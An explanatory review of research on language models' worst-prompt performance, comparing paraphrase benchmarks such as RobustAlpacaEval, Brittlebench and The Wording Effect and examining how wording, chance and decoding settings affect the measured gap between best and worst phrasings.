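# Worst-Prompt Performance of Language Models and the Difficulty of Predicting It

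## What worst-prompt performance measures

Worst-prompt performance is the score a language model gets when each request is worded as the prompt it handles worst, out of several with the same meaning. The quality of a model's answers can vary widely across such prompts. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) argues that the low end of that range is crucial to measure.

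One example uses the email subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!". The first prompt told Llama-2-7B-chat, a small chat model that Meta released in 2023, to go by the subject and "determine whether the email should be treated as spam or not". The second began "Examine the email topic to ascertain if it should be categorized as spam." Both are fluent English, though the second is a bit stiff. The model replied to the first that the email was probably spam because the phrase was sensational. It replied to the second that the email did not look like spam, citing among its reasons that the email addressed a specific person and contained no obvious spelling mistakes, although the prompt included only a subject line. A judge model scored the first answer 0.9922 out of 1 and the second 0.0005.

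### When two wordings make the same request

A *case* is one concrete request or test question, whatever its wording. A *phrasing* is one wording of a case, and a *paraphrase* is a phrasing that keeps the meaning and reads fluently. The spam question is one case in Cao and colleagues' benchmark RobustAlpacaEval, which has eleven phrasings of every case, the original and ten paraphrases.

Whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning is a matter of judgement. In their conference slides, Cao and colleagues show a request for a weekly exercise plan in four wordings. One wording includes "a rest day in between" and another "a day of rest". A plan with Sunday as the rest day satisfies the second but arguably not the first. The spam pair also differs slightly, since one wording refers to the email's subject and the other to its topic. Few people would act differently on either pair, which is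 roughly the standard for keeping the meaning. GPT-4 drafted the paraphrases, and human reviewers read them and corrected those that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural.

Changes to a prompt can be checked more strictly when the question has a fixed answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt keeps all the information needed to reach it. A judge model checked 100 instances of every kind of change on every test set, and three expert annotators also labelled samples of the riskiest kinds. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged instances. However, some of the changes are not paraphrases, because they introduce typos, split words and stray characters that preserve the answer but make the prompt less fluent. Cao and colleagues deliberately excluded such changes because flawed prompts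 are expected to get worse answers.

Checking paraphrases matters more for a worst score than for an average, because a single defective phrasing is enough to set the minimum. If 0.2% of paraphrases lost something essential, independently of one another, about 2% of cases with ten paraphrases each would contain at least one defective wording. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) found defective prompts in a public collection and removed them by hand. One read "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?", and only "other location" counted as correct. Failing that prompt doesn't show that a model is fragile, because nobody could guess the answer without a list of the permitted labels.

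### Templates and whole requests

The Eiffel Tower prompt came from a *template*, an instruction wording that researchers reuse across all the cases of a task, with a slot for each case's data. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, define a template as a mapping from a data sample to a text instruction and an expected response. Much of the earlier work on wording compared templates. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, tested four on OPT-175B, a large model from Meta, for sorting news articles by topic. Accuracy over 1,000 articles ranged from 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" to 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?".

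People who type into a chatbot rarely separate the instruction from the input. Cao and colleagues give the example of customer service. In a template, a fixed instruction tells the model to act as a customer service representative, and a separate line says that a customer has been unable to sign in for four days. A real user puts both in one sentence, so rewording it changes the instruction and the input at once. Cao and colleagues object that studies of templates don't account for how the input is phrased, or for the fact that the best instruction may differ from case to case. The second objection is more fundamental, as a small example shows.

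### Two cases, two phrasings

Let phrasing A be right on case 1 and wrong on case 2, and let phrasing B be the reverse.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Average over cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing A | right | wrong | 50% |
| Phrasing B | wrong | right | 50% |
| Worst phrasing of each case | wrong | wrong | 0% |
| Best phrasing of each case | right | right | 100% |

If A and B are templates, they perform equally well on average, so a researcher who compares their averages finds no sensitivity to wording. But a user with case 1 who words it like B gets a wrong answer every time. Worst-template performance averages over cases first and then takes the minimum across templates, while worst-prompt performance takes the minimum within each case and then averages.

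| Measure | Calculation | In the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | Average over cases, using the wording the benchmark came with | 50% | How does the model do on the test as published? |
| Average score | Mean over all phrasings and cases | 50% | What should someone expect whose wording is a random draw from those tested? |
| Worst-prompt performance | Lowest score for each case, then the average | 0% | How does the model do if every request arrives in its least favourable wording? |
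| Best-prompt performance | Highest score for each case, then the average | 100% | How would it do if every request arrived in its most favourable wording? |
| Best-to-worst gap | Best-prompt minus worst-prompt performance | 100 points | How much of the result hangs on wording, case by case? |
| Worst-template performance | Average for each template, then the lowest | 50% | How badly can one fixed instruction do over a whole task? |
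| Gap between templates | Best template's average minus the worst's | 0 points | How much could a developer gain by choosing a better instruction? |

The gap between templates can never exceed the case-by-case gap. A template's score on each case is at most the best score on that case, so its average is at most the average of the best scores. Likewise, its average is at least the average of the worst scores. Sadrieh measures the difference between the two gaps as one minus the ratio of the template gap to the case-by-case gap. In the toy example this equals 1, which means that a ranking of templates shows none of the sensitivity. Across eleven test sets and four small models that Sadrieh trained in various ways, it averaged 54%, though some of the apparent sensitivity may be due to chance. It passed 70% on two language-understanding tests, ANLI and WiC, but was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion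 test where a few templates did badly on nearly everything.

Sadrieh also shows a one-billion-parameter Llama model's actual answers to six questions under seven templates. The questions come from COPA, a test in which the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. The best template got five questions right and the worst ones got two, so worst-template performance was 33% and the gap between templates was 50 points. Every question had at least one template that worked and one that failed, so worst-prompt performance was 0% and best-prompt performance was 100%. These were the questions on which the model's answers varied most, so the grid illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence of how often answers vary this much. Under the best template, the model chose the second alternative all six times, and that alternative was correct in five, so the high score may reflect a lucky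 habit rather than a wording that suits the model.

Papers differ in how they measure the gap between the best and worst prompts. Sadrieh and Štefánik compute their "best-to-worst prompt gap" between templates. Cao and colleagues compute theirs within each case, although Sadrieh's thesis lists Cao and colleagues' study among those that rank templates.

A low worst score can come from sensitivity to wording or from cases that are too hard for the model, and the score alone doesn't show which. Suppose that A and B are both right on case 1 and both wrong on case 2. The average is still 50%, but the worst and best scores are also 50% and the gap is zero, because case 2 is too hard for the model under either prompt. Romanou and colleagues separate the two causes by splitting the variance of right and wrong answers into variance between cases (difficulty) and variance within cases (wording). Here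 all of the variance is between cases, whereas in the original grid all of it is within them. Sadrieh notes that measures of within-case variation can make a model look stable when it is consistently wrong, since a case it fails under every template shows no variation. The thesis therefore reports variation only for cases the model solves under at least one template.

Cao and colleagues describe worst-prompt performance as a lower bound on a model's performance, but the bound holds only for the phrasings they tried. Adding a phrasing can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the worst score over all possible wordings is at or below the published figure. For the same reason, two worst scores are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of phrasings.

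### Scores without a right answer

An exercise plan is not right or wrong, and for requests of this sort researchers often use a *win rate*: the estimated probability that a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to a reference model's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

win rate = 100 × average over requests of f(tested answer, reference answer, request),

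where f is the judge's probability of preferring the tested answer. A reference model compared with itself gets 50%, or 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means parity. Cao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo both as the reference and as the judge. The 0.9922 for the first spam answer therefore means that the judge was almost certain it preferred the small Llama model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's own.

A win rate measures how confident the judge is that one answer is better than another, not how much better it is, so a decent answer can score near zero against a slightly stronger one if the judge is confident. Judges also favor longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues told a version of GPT-4 to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose to 64.3%, and when they told it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%. A paraphrase that happens to draw a longer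 answer might therefore raise the win rate without improving the substance.

### Who needs the worst case

A company that runs one instruction over thousands of support tickets can write ten templates, test them on labelled examples and keep the best, so the template scores are the right ones for it to look at. Someone with a single question has no labelled examples. Cao and colleagues point out that automatic methods for improving prompts usually need a lot of labelled data, and that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary users to master prompt design. This person writes one phrasing, gets one answer, and often cannot tell from the answer whether another wording would have done better.

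Worst-prompt performance measures how bad the result can be for users with an unlucky phrasing, not what a typical user is likely to experience. If ten of eleven phrasings work, most users will get a good answer, and the average is the better forecast, provided that real users write much as the paraphrases do. The worst score matters more when a bad answer does far more harm than a good one does good, and when nobody checks the answers.

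### Spotting a bad phrasing beforehand

If users or software could recognise a bad phrasing before the model answers, they could reword the request and avoid much of the danger. Researchers have looked for warning signs in a quantity called perplexity and in the model's internal state.

*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a model. Models process text in small units called tokens, and for each token they assign a probability given what came before. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines perplexity as the exponentiated average negative log-likelihood of a sequence. For a text W of N tokens this comes to the form printed in *PLPP* (2024), a paper on models that handle both images and text:

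perplexity(W) = P(W)^(−1/N),

where P(W) is the probability of the whole text, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a two-token text has token probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, then P(W) is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower means more expected. Gonen and colleagues proposed that a prompt works better when its perplexity is lower, on the reasoning that a model does better with language like that in its training data. Computing perplexity requires no correct answers, which is what makes it attractive for a user without a test set.

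*Hidden states* are the long lists of numbers that a model computes in its internal layers while it reads a prompt. They may contain information about the prompt that is not apparent from its wording. To test this, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts some property, in this case how well the model will answer. Cao and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of phrasings of the same case and measured its *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which it picked the better-scoring phrasing. Guessing gives 50%.

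Researchers study worst-prompt performance in several ways. Some run models on sets of paraphrases, repeat the same prompt to measure how much scores vary by chance, or compare which phrasings fail for different models. Others try to predict failures or search for the wording that lowers performance most. Statisticians study what they can guarantee about untested phrasings from a sample of tested ones, and engineers test ways to improve worst-case performance during training or while the model runs. A smaller group of studies looks at the prompts that ordinary people write.

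## Paraphrase benchmarks and the size of the best-to-worst gap

In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only formatting, such as separators, casing and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning, according to Sadrieh's literature review. That is the largest gap they found, so it doesn't show how large the typical gap is. Moran Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrased instructions across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that the choice of paraphrase could change which model ranked higher. Both groups varied the template but not the wording of the individual case.

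### RobustAlpacaEval

Cao and colleagues reworded whole requests from TinyAlpacaEval, a condensed version of AlpacaEval, which is a benchmark of open-ended requests. GPT-4 drafted the paraphrases, following instructions with worked examples, one of which changes "I have this text" to "I possess this text". To measure how much the paraphrases differed, the team counted the word edits needed to turn one into another and divided by the average length of the two. The result averaged 0.72, or about seven edits for every ten words.

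The test covered ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-1106) and six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered all eleven phrasings of every request. The scores are percentage win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, so 50 means parity. The gap column is the best score minus the worst.

| Model | Original wording | Worst | Average | Best | Gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
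| Gemma-1.1-2b-it | 16.32 | 4.42 | 15.27 | 36.60 | 32.18 | 11.78 |
| ChatGPT | 17.46 | 5.44 | 19.96 | 39.88 | 34.44 | 12.86 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 24.56 | 4.22 | 21.82 | 45.26 | 41.04 | 14.60 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.61 | 5.42 | 19.52 | 43.54 | 38.12 | 13.32 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 27.48 | 4.83 | 23.97 | 52.05 | 47.22 | 16.25 |
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 29.57 | 8.73 | 31.04 | 62.38 | 53.65 | 19.07 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 32.23 | 9.38 | 29.18 | 54.86 | 45.48 | 15.61 |

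Every model's worst-prompt performance is below 10, and the smallest gap between best and worst is 32 points. Llama-2-70B-chat averages 29.18. With the best phrasing of every request, it would score 54.86, meaning the judge would slightly prefer it to GPT-4 Turbo, but with the worst it would score 9.38, winning less than one comparison in ten.

The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and all are far behind current ones. The table is decent evidence about small and mid-sized chat models of that period, but it can't settle how newer models behave. Cao and colleagues also give no error bars, which they considered less pertinent to a preliminary assessment. The gap grows with the number of phrasings tried. For Llama-2-70B-chat, it averages 16 points with two phrasings and 45 with all eleven.

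Models rank differently on the original wording than in the other columns. Llama-2-70B-chat beats Gemma-7B on the original wording and on the worst one, but Gemma-7B is ahead on the average and well ahead on the best. ChatGPT trails Mistral by seven points on the original wording but scores higher on the worst one. Cao and colleagues found that the original score ranks models reliably within a family such as Llama, but much less reliably between families.

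They also conclude that larger models are no more robust, because the standard deviation rises from 13.3 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama to 15.6 for the 70-billion-parameter version. I would not rely much on this conclusion.

The win rate cannot fall below zero, so a weak model that loses nearly every comparison has little room to vary. Larger models vary more in points, but their standard deviation is smaller relative to their average score. That ratio falls from 0.68 to 0.53 between those two Llamas, and from 0.77 to 0.61 between the two Gemmas.

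### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues tested newer models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, and six open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. Their main experiments used six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

They changed the questions in fifteen ways, of which only three are paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote one version with different words, one with different sentence structure and one with no rules about what to change. Three annotators rated paraphrase quality from 1 to 5, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5. The other twelve changes fall into three groups:

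- six word-level changes, such as typos, missing function words and stray spaces
- three kinds of padding, which put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt
- three additions, such as a persona or an emotional phrase

The drop reported for each group is the difference in accuracy between the original questions and the single worst kind of change in that group. The brackets show 95% intervals.

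| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Drop, worst kind of paraphrase | Drop, worst word-level change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 0.38 (0.00 to 1.49) | 6.49 (4.22 to 10.12) |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 73.97 | 5.66 (0.69 to 12.35) | 9.32 (4.08 to 17.22) |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 0.49 (0.17 to 1.18) | 7.54 (3.19 to 15.60) |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 0.60 (0.06 to 1.27) | 8.50 (3.47 to 17.54) |
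| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.41 | 0.88 (0.18 to 1.95) | 7.49 (5.40 to 15.18) |

Paraphrases barely affected Claude Opus 4.5. Its 0.38-point drop comes from the version with different sentence structure, and it did slightly better on the free rewording than on the original questions. GPT-5 lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points under each of the three kinds of paraphrase, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal internal reasoning and treat its results as a lower bound on what it can do. GPT-5's interval is also very wide because the effect differs a lot between the six tests. The intervals come from resampling those tests, so they don't account for variation between runs of the same prompt.

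Llama-3.1-70B gained about two points from paraphrases when the prompt contained no solved examples, but lost three to four points when it included some. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B gained from all three kinds of paraphrase in both cases.

### The Wording Effect

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap, averaging 74.7 percentage points between worst-case and best-case accuracy. It tested eight open-weight models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems each from GSM8K (grade-school maths), MMLU and MATH-Hard (harder maths).

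One language model rewrites each problem, and a second discards rewrites that would change the correct answer. The model under test then answers the original and every surviving variation, about 20 per problem, and a third model marks the answers right or wrong. From these marks Thakur and colleagues compute

- Best = share of problems answered correctly under at least one phrasing
- Worst = share of problems answered correctly under every phrasing
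- Span = Best − Worst

The span is the share of problems that the model gets right under some phrasings and wrong under others. It averages 74.7 points across 24 model-benchmark pairs. Of this, 28.8 points come from problems that the model failed in the original wording but solved in at least one other, and 45.9 points come from problems that it solved in the original wording but failed in at least one other.

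Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 467 of 500 GSM8K problems (93.4%) as published. It solved 496 under at least one phrasing and 191 under all of them. The 305 problems it solved under some phrasings but not others make up its best-to-worst gap of 61 percentage points.

This is the same best-to-worst gap that Cao and colleagues compute, but with right-or-wrong scores instead of win rates. It is a harsh measure, since a problem counts as failed in the worst case if even one of 21 attempts fails.

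Thakur and colleagues argue that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because strong models lose far more from rewording than they gain. This is partly because strong models start near the maximum score. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, starts at 94.8% on GSM8K and can't gain more than 5.2 points. But on the same benchmark, the two strongest models have the smallest best-to-worst gaps (61 points each), while Mistral-7B, which starts at 48.4%, has a gap of 88 points.

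The exact size of the span is doubtful because Thakur and colleagues, as they acknowledge, ran no human check on the rewrites or the marking, and some of the rewrites look suspect. Their opening example is a problem about the total thickness of four books. The rewrite that Phi-4 fails turns the problem into a series of questions, and the portion they print contains none of the measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information, which was correct if the full rewrite also lacks the measurements. Turning problems into a series of questions broke more correct answers than any other kind of rewrite (48.9%). The kinds of rewrite also include "content removal" and "added ambiguity", which are hard to reconcile with the requirement that a problem's meaning stay fixed.

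If each accepted variation had an independent one-in-fifty chance of being defective, about a third of problems with 20 variations would have at least one defective variation.

Thakur and colleagues reran the pipeline with other models in the three supporting roles. The order of the models from most to least fragile hardly changed, but the average span fell to between 60 and 62 points. They describe the shifts as within their confidence intervals, but the losses moved by up to 11.9 points and the intervals extend at most 4.4 points either way. Qwen3-8B also scored strangely low on GSM8K, with 48.0% against 87.6% for the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B, although it did better than that model on MMLU. This looks more like a fault in collecting or marking the answers than a weakness in arithmetic.

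The paper has a smaller inconsistency in its counts. It reports an average of 20.2 variations per problem when describing the set-up, but roughly 13 in a later analysis, where 67.2% of problems change between right and wrong. By the paper's own definitions, that share should equal the span of 74.7.

### Why the figures differ

Both of the newer studies tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Brittlebench, the worst kind of paraphrase lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 0.6 points across six tests that include MMLU, and all three kinds slightly raised Llama-3.1-8B's score when the prompt contained no solved examples. In *The Wording Effect*, rewording lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score from 72.0% to 21.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 62.2% to 16.4%. Since the models are the same, the difference must come from the method.

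| Study | Phrasings of each case | Type of task | How the worst score is taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 11 | Open-ended requests, scored by win rate | Lowest score for each case, then the average |
| Romanou and colleagues, paraphrases | 3, plus the original | Multiple choice | Average for each kind of paraphrase, then the lowest |
| Thakur and colleagues | About 21 | Maths and multiple choice | A case counts only if every phrasing succeeds |

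Most of the difference probably comes from the last column. Suppose a paraphrase makes a model fail ten questions it used to get right and solve ten it used to get wrong. Average accuracy doesn't change, so the drop that Romanou and colleagues report would be zero, while Thakur and colleagues would count all twenty questions towards the span. Brittlebench's paraphrase figures are close to worst-template performance, in that every question gets the same kind of rewording before anyone takes a minimum. They measure a paraphrase's average effect on accuracy, so we can't tell from them how many individual users would get a different result.

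Testing more phrasings adds to the effect, because a single random variation reveals only 30% of the problems that Thakur and colleagues eventually found to change. The kind of rewording also adds to it, because their variations include personas, reordered paragraphs and problems rewritten as program-like statements, which are bigger changes than Brittlebench's three paraphrases.

The average span in *The Wording Effect* is nearly the same on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and GSM8K, which is not, at about 78 and 77 points. The type of task can still matter, because open-ended answers leave more room for variation. A judge can strongly prefer one acceptable answer to another, while a multiple-choice score changes only when the model picks a different letter.

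Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier for language models to answer, either because they standardise the language or because models do better with text that a model wrote. If so, real users' rewordings could hurt performance more than Brittlebench's paraphrases do. The gains for the two Llama 3.1 models fit this idea, but Cao and colleagues' results don't, because five of their seven models did better on the original wording than on average across all eleven wordings. The idea also can't explain why the studies differ, because language models drafted the rewordings in all three.

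None of the three papers gives a per-case worst score for a frontier model. The strongest models Cao and colleagues tested are years old, Thakur and colleagues tested nothing above 34 billion parameters, and the third paper's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are drops in average accuracy.

### Separating hard questions from unlucky wordings

Romanou and colleagues do look inside individual cases when they split the variance of a model's results between difficulty and wording. Let Y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, let D stand for the question and P for the change made to it. Then

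Var(Y) = Var_D( E_P[Y | D] ) + E_D[ Var_P(Y | D) ].

The first term, difficulty, is how much the model's accuracy on each question, measured over all its versions, varies between questions. The second term, sensitivity to wording, is the variance between versions of a single question, averaged over the questions. Romanou and colleagues call the second term's share of the total the brittleness score.

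Suppose a model answers three questions, each in four versions. It gets all four versions of the first question right, two of the second, and none of the third. Its overall accuracy is 50%, so the total variance is 0.25. The accuracies per question are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their variance is 0.167. The variances within the questions are 0, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.083. These two parts add up to the total variance, and the brittleness score is the within-question share, one third.

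The score is about one half for most of the open-weight models and lower, but still above a quarter, for the two commercial models. This is compatible with their small drops in average accuracy, because answers that change in opposite directions cancel out in the average but still add to the variance.

Wording accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while difficulty dominates on the other four tests. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar competence on MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in robustness to wording. Guessing could produce the same pattern, particularly on a test as hard as GPQA, because a model unsure between two options may switch between them for any small reason.

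The score is an upper bound on the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once and couldn't separate that effect from variation between runs of an identical prompt. The score also covers all fifteen kinds of change. Typos and padding hurt most of the models more than paraphrases did, so the share due to paraphrases alone is presumably smaller. A more aggressive list of changes would raise every model's score, so comparisons between models on the same list are safer than any single percentage.

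### How much of the gap belongs to particular cases

In Sadrieh's thesis, the interaction between wording and example accounts for an average of 54% of the case-by-case gap. This is a share of the best-to-worst gap, not of the variance, so it isn't comparable with the brittleness scores, even though both are near one half.

The templates in the thesis are ones that people wrote, between 5 and 15 for each test, and the models always chose the most likely next token, which removes random sampling as a source of variation. The average conceals large differences between the four models:

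| Model | Share of the gap due to interaction |
|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 56.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.5% |

For a typical model here, comparing only the best and worst templates misses about half of the sensitivity to wording. This supports Cao and colleagues' decision to take the minimum within each case. It also means that choosing a better template can only partly solve the problem.

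The share is lower for the larger model in both families, and much lower for Qwen. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest has only 8 billion parameters. If the share kept falling with model size, template averages would capture more of the gap in large models than in these.

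## Repeated runs and how much of the gap is chance

A model can score differently on the same prompt because most chatbots pick each token partly at random, and a judge model may rate the same answer differently the second time. This variation between repeated runs and judgments of an unchanged phrasing is called *run-to-run noise*. It distorts worst-prompt performance more than average performance, because random highs and lows cancel out in an average, while taking the minimum favors scores that are low by chance.

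### The lowest of eleven equal phrasings

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a case well, whatever the wording, and a researcher runs each of eleven phrasings once, scoring a good answer 1 and a bad one 0. The chance that all eleven fail is 0.7^11, or about 2%, so the best score is 1 in about 98% of cases. The chance that all eleven succeed is 0.3^11, or about two in a million, so the worst score is almost always 0. The average gap between the best and worst scores would be about 98 percentage points, even though wording has no effect on the model's performance.

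Adding cases doesn't close the gap. With a thousand cases, the average score would settle near 30%, but the minimum for nearly every case would still be 0, so the worst-prompt score would be near 0.

A reliable model has the same problem if there are enough phrasings. If it answers each of 21 versions of a maths problem correctly 95% of the time, it gets all of them right only 34% of the time and almost always gets at least one right. The span, as Thakur and colleagues define it, would be about 66 points even if wording had no effect. Their average span was 74.7 points. Such a figure needs a control for chance, but this doesn't show that their result is mostly chance, because a model that varies less from run to run would have a much smaller span.

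### Eleven phrasings in RobustAlpacaEval

The appendix of the RobustAlpacaEval paper shows how Llama-2-70B-chat's scores change as the number of phrasings grows. For each number, Cao and colleagues took every possible set of that many phrasings from the eleven and averaged the worst score and, separately, the best score across sets. The last column below is the gap that would result if the scores on each case were normally distributed with the reported standard deviation of 15.61.

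| Phrasings | Worst | Best | Gap | Gap expected from a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | 29.18 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 21.01 | 37.34 | 16.33 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 17.48 | 41.97 | 24.49 | 26.4 |
| 4 | 15.40 | 45.17 | 29.77 | 32.1 |
| 5 | 13.95 | 47.55 | 33.60 | 36.3 |
| 6 | 12.85 | 49.42 | 36.57 | 39.6 |
| 7 | 11.95 | 50.94 | 38.98 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 11.19 | 52.18 | 40.99 | 44.4 |
| 9 | 10.53 | 53.23 | 42.70 | 46.4 |
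| 10 | 9.93 | 54.11 | 44.18 | 48.0 |
| 11 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 45.48 | 49.5 |

The highest and lowest of eleven draws from a bell curve differ by about 3.17 standard deviations on average, which is about 50 points here. The observed gap is 45.48 points. The bell curve gives a gap 8 or 9% too large in every row, probably because win rates can't fall below zero and many of them are close to it. The best score is 25.7 points above the average, while the worst is only 19.8 below.

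For all seven models in the benchmark's main score table, the gap is between 2.7 and 2.9 standard deviations. So the gap adds almost no information to the standard deviation. Both measure how widely the scores spread, and neither can be used to tell whether the wording, the random choice of tokens or the judge caused the spread.

Cao and colleagues chose ten paraphrases per case because the worst and best scores level off as they added phrasings. But the extremes of random draws also level off. The average gap between the highest and lowest draws from a bell curve is 3.2 standard deviations for 11 draws, 3.7 for 20 and 5.0 for 100. The flattening curve is therefore weak evidence that eleven phrasings come close to the true worst case. Adding the eleventh still lowered the worst score by half a point.

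The coin-flip illustration is too extreme for this benchmark. Llama-2-70B-chat averages close to 30%, but its best-prompt score is 54.86, not the 98 that coin flips would give. A 30% coin flip also has a standard deviation of 46 points, about three times the one reported. A milder version still fits, in which the model loses some cases nearly every time and has a roughly even chance on the rest.

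The paper doesn't settle the matter, because it gives no sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and mentions no repeated runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the paper among evaluations that run a model once per prompt.

Some of the gap would remain even if much of the variance within cases were noise, because variances add and standard deviations don't. If half of that variance were noise, the standard deviation due to wording would fall from 15.6 to 11.0, and the gap would shrink to roughly 32 points. If nine-tenths were noise, the gap would be about 14 points.

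Running the original wording of each case eleven times, judging every answer, and computing the gap as before would show which of these is closer to the truth. A gap near 45 points would mean that paraphrasing adds little or nothing beyond the effect of repetition, and a gap of 10 would mean that most of the spread comes from wording. Judging one saved answer eleven times would show how much the judge's scores vary on their own.

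### What temperature zero does

Many researchers try to avoid the problem with greedy decoding, which means setting the temperature to zero so that the model always takes the most likely next token. In *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026), the model answers each paraphrase of a prompt this way, and the score is the share of paraphrases that produce the most common answer. The paper argues that this removes sampling noise entirely, so any remaining variation comes from the model's response to the wording.

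Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, replies in effect that greedy decoding hides the uncertainty without removing it. Suppose a model gives the right answer 51% of the time under one wording and 49% under another. Greedy decoding makes it right every time under the first and wrong every time under the second, so the measured effect of wording is 100 points when the actual difference in probability is 2 points. Greedy decoding can also hide a large difference. A model that is right 90% of the time under one wording and 55% under another looks perfectly stable, because the right answer is the most likely one in both cases.

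A greedy run shows whether rewording the prompt changes the model's top answer, which is useful to know if the product also uses greedy decoding. It doesn't show how much rewording changes the chance of a good answer. This limitation applies to the 54% interaction share in Sadrieh's thesis, which is based on greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding isn't perfectly repeatable. Haase and colleagues attribute the variation to small rounding differences, which arise from how graphics processors split up and batch calculations. Messing cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which this kind of variation produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero.

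### Studies that repeat the same prompt

Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts, 100 runs of each, and each provider's default settings. An automatic scorer rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each answer. They then estimated how much of the variance came from each source.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
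|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% (the remainder) |
| Same model, same prompt, another run | 10.6% | 33.7% |

For someone who has already chosen a model, the first row no longer applies. For originality, changing the prompt then matters over four times as much as rerunning it, but for the number of ideas it matters less than half as much. The amount of noise therefore depends heavily on the measure, even for the same answers. Noise in originality is low partly because each answer's score is an average over all its ideas, from about 14 to more than 150, which smooths out chance.

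The 36% is a poor guide to the effect of paraphrasing. Five of the ten prompts used deliberate strategies, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. Four others made minor changes (a synonymous rewording, a formatting rule, a new order and some typos) and scored about the same as the plain request. The effect of prompts on originality therefore comes mainly from prompts that a user would not regard as the same request. The study also tested only one case, a plastic bottle, so it can't show whether a wording that works for one case fails for another, which is the variation that worst-prompt performance measures.

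Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, compare several requests with several phrasings of each. They split the variance of the responses into three parts. If v is the value of a response, I the user's intent and p a phrasing of it, the parts are

- intent: Var_I( E[v | I] )
- articulation, meaning the wording: E_I[ Var_p( E[v | p] ) ]
- uncertainty: E_I[ E_p( Var(v | p) ) ]

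They rescale v so that the three add up to 1. The second term uses the average response to each phrasing, so a single run isn't enough to compute it. Even with several runs, a little noise remains, because an average over R runs has 1/R of the noise variance of one run. Unless researchers subtract that, the wording looks slightly more important than it is.

One study tested five Llama and Gemma models on requests about health, logistics, finance, travel and social planning, paraphrasing each prompt by translating it through a series of languages and back into English. Larger models generally gave more weight to the user's intent but were also more sensitive to the wording. The gains with size were uneven and often modest.

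The brittleness score of Romanou and colleagues rests on single runs, so it merges the second and third terms and is only an upper bound on the effect of wording. If the earlier model with a 30% chance of success on every case and every wording were tested once on each of fifteen versions of every question, the score would come out at about 93% wording and 7% difficulty, although the true wording share is zero. Brittlebench's own figures are probably much less inflated, because the multiple-choice tests ask only for a letter and Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero. The warning about greedy decoding does apply to the Claude Opus 4.5 results, however.

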